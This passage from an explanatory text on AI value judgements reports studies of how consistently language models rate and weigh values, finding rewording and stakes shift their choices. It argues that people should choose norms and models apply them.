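Language models could also supply the judgements. For *VALUEFLOW*, several models rated 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models compared texts instead, and the researchers calculated scores from the comparisons, disagreement fell to 29%. The scores from comparisons also matched the sign of human labels more often, 86.8% of the time instead of 82.5%.

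Even 29% is a lot for choosing norms, since a wrong sign can count a harm as a benefit. Comparisons also can't show where zero is. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the line between support and opposition depends on how the researchers scaled the scores and which texts they included. Language models' comparisons are therefore better for judging which of two norms does more for privacy than whether either one helps privacy at all.

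Letting a model weigh the values itself in each situation seems riskier. Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models three dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak before the legal review their instructions required. Rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas.

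Models do better when they have a standard to apply. *ContextAdapt* (2026) used professional rules to test how 12 models adapted the same values to different professions, and the models almost always chose an appropriate action. But raising the stakes sometimes changed their behaviour considerably, even when the rule stayed the same.

The contrast supports having people choose the norms and models apply them, although the two tests also differ in other ways. A developer who needs a model's judgement about an unlisted case can reword the case several times, give it to more than one model, and ask a person to decide when the answers conflict.
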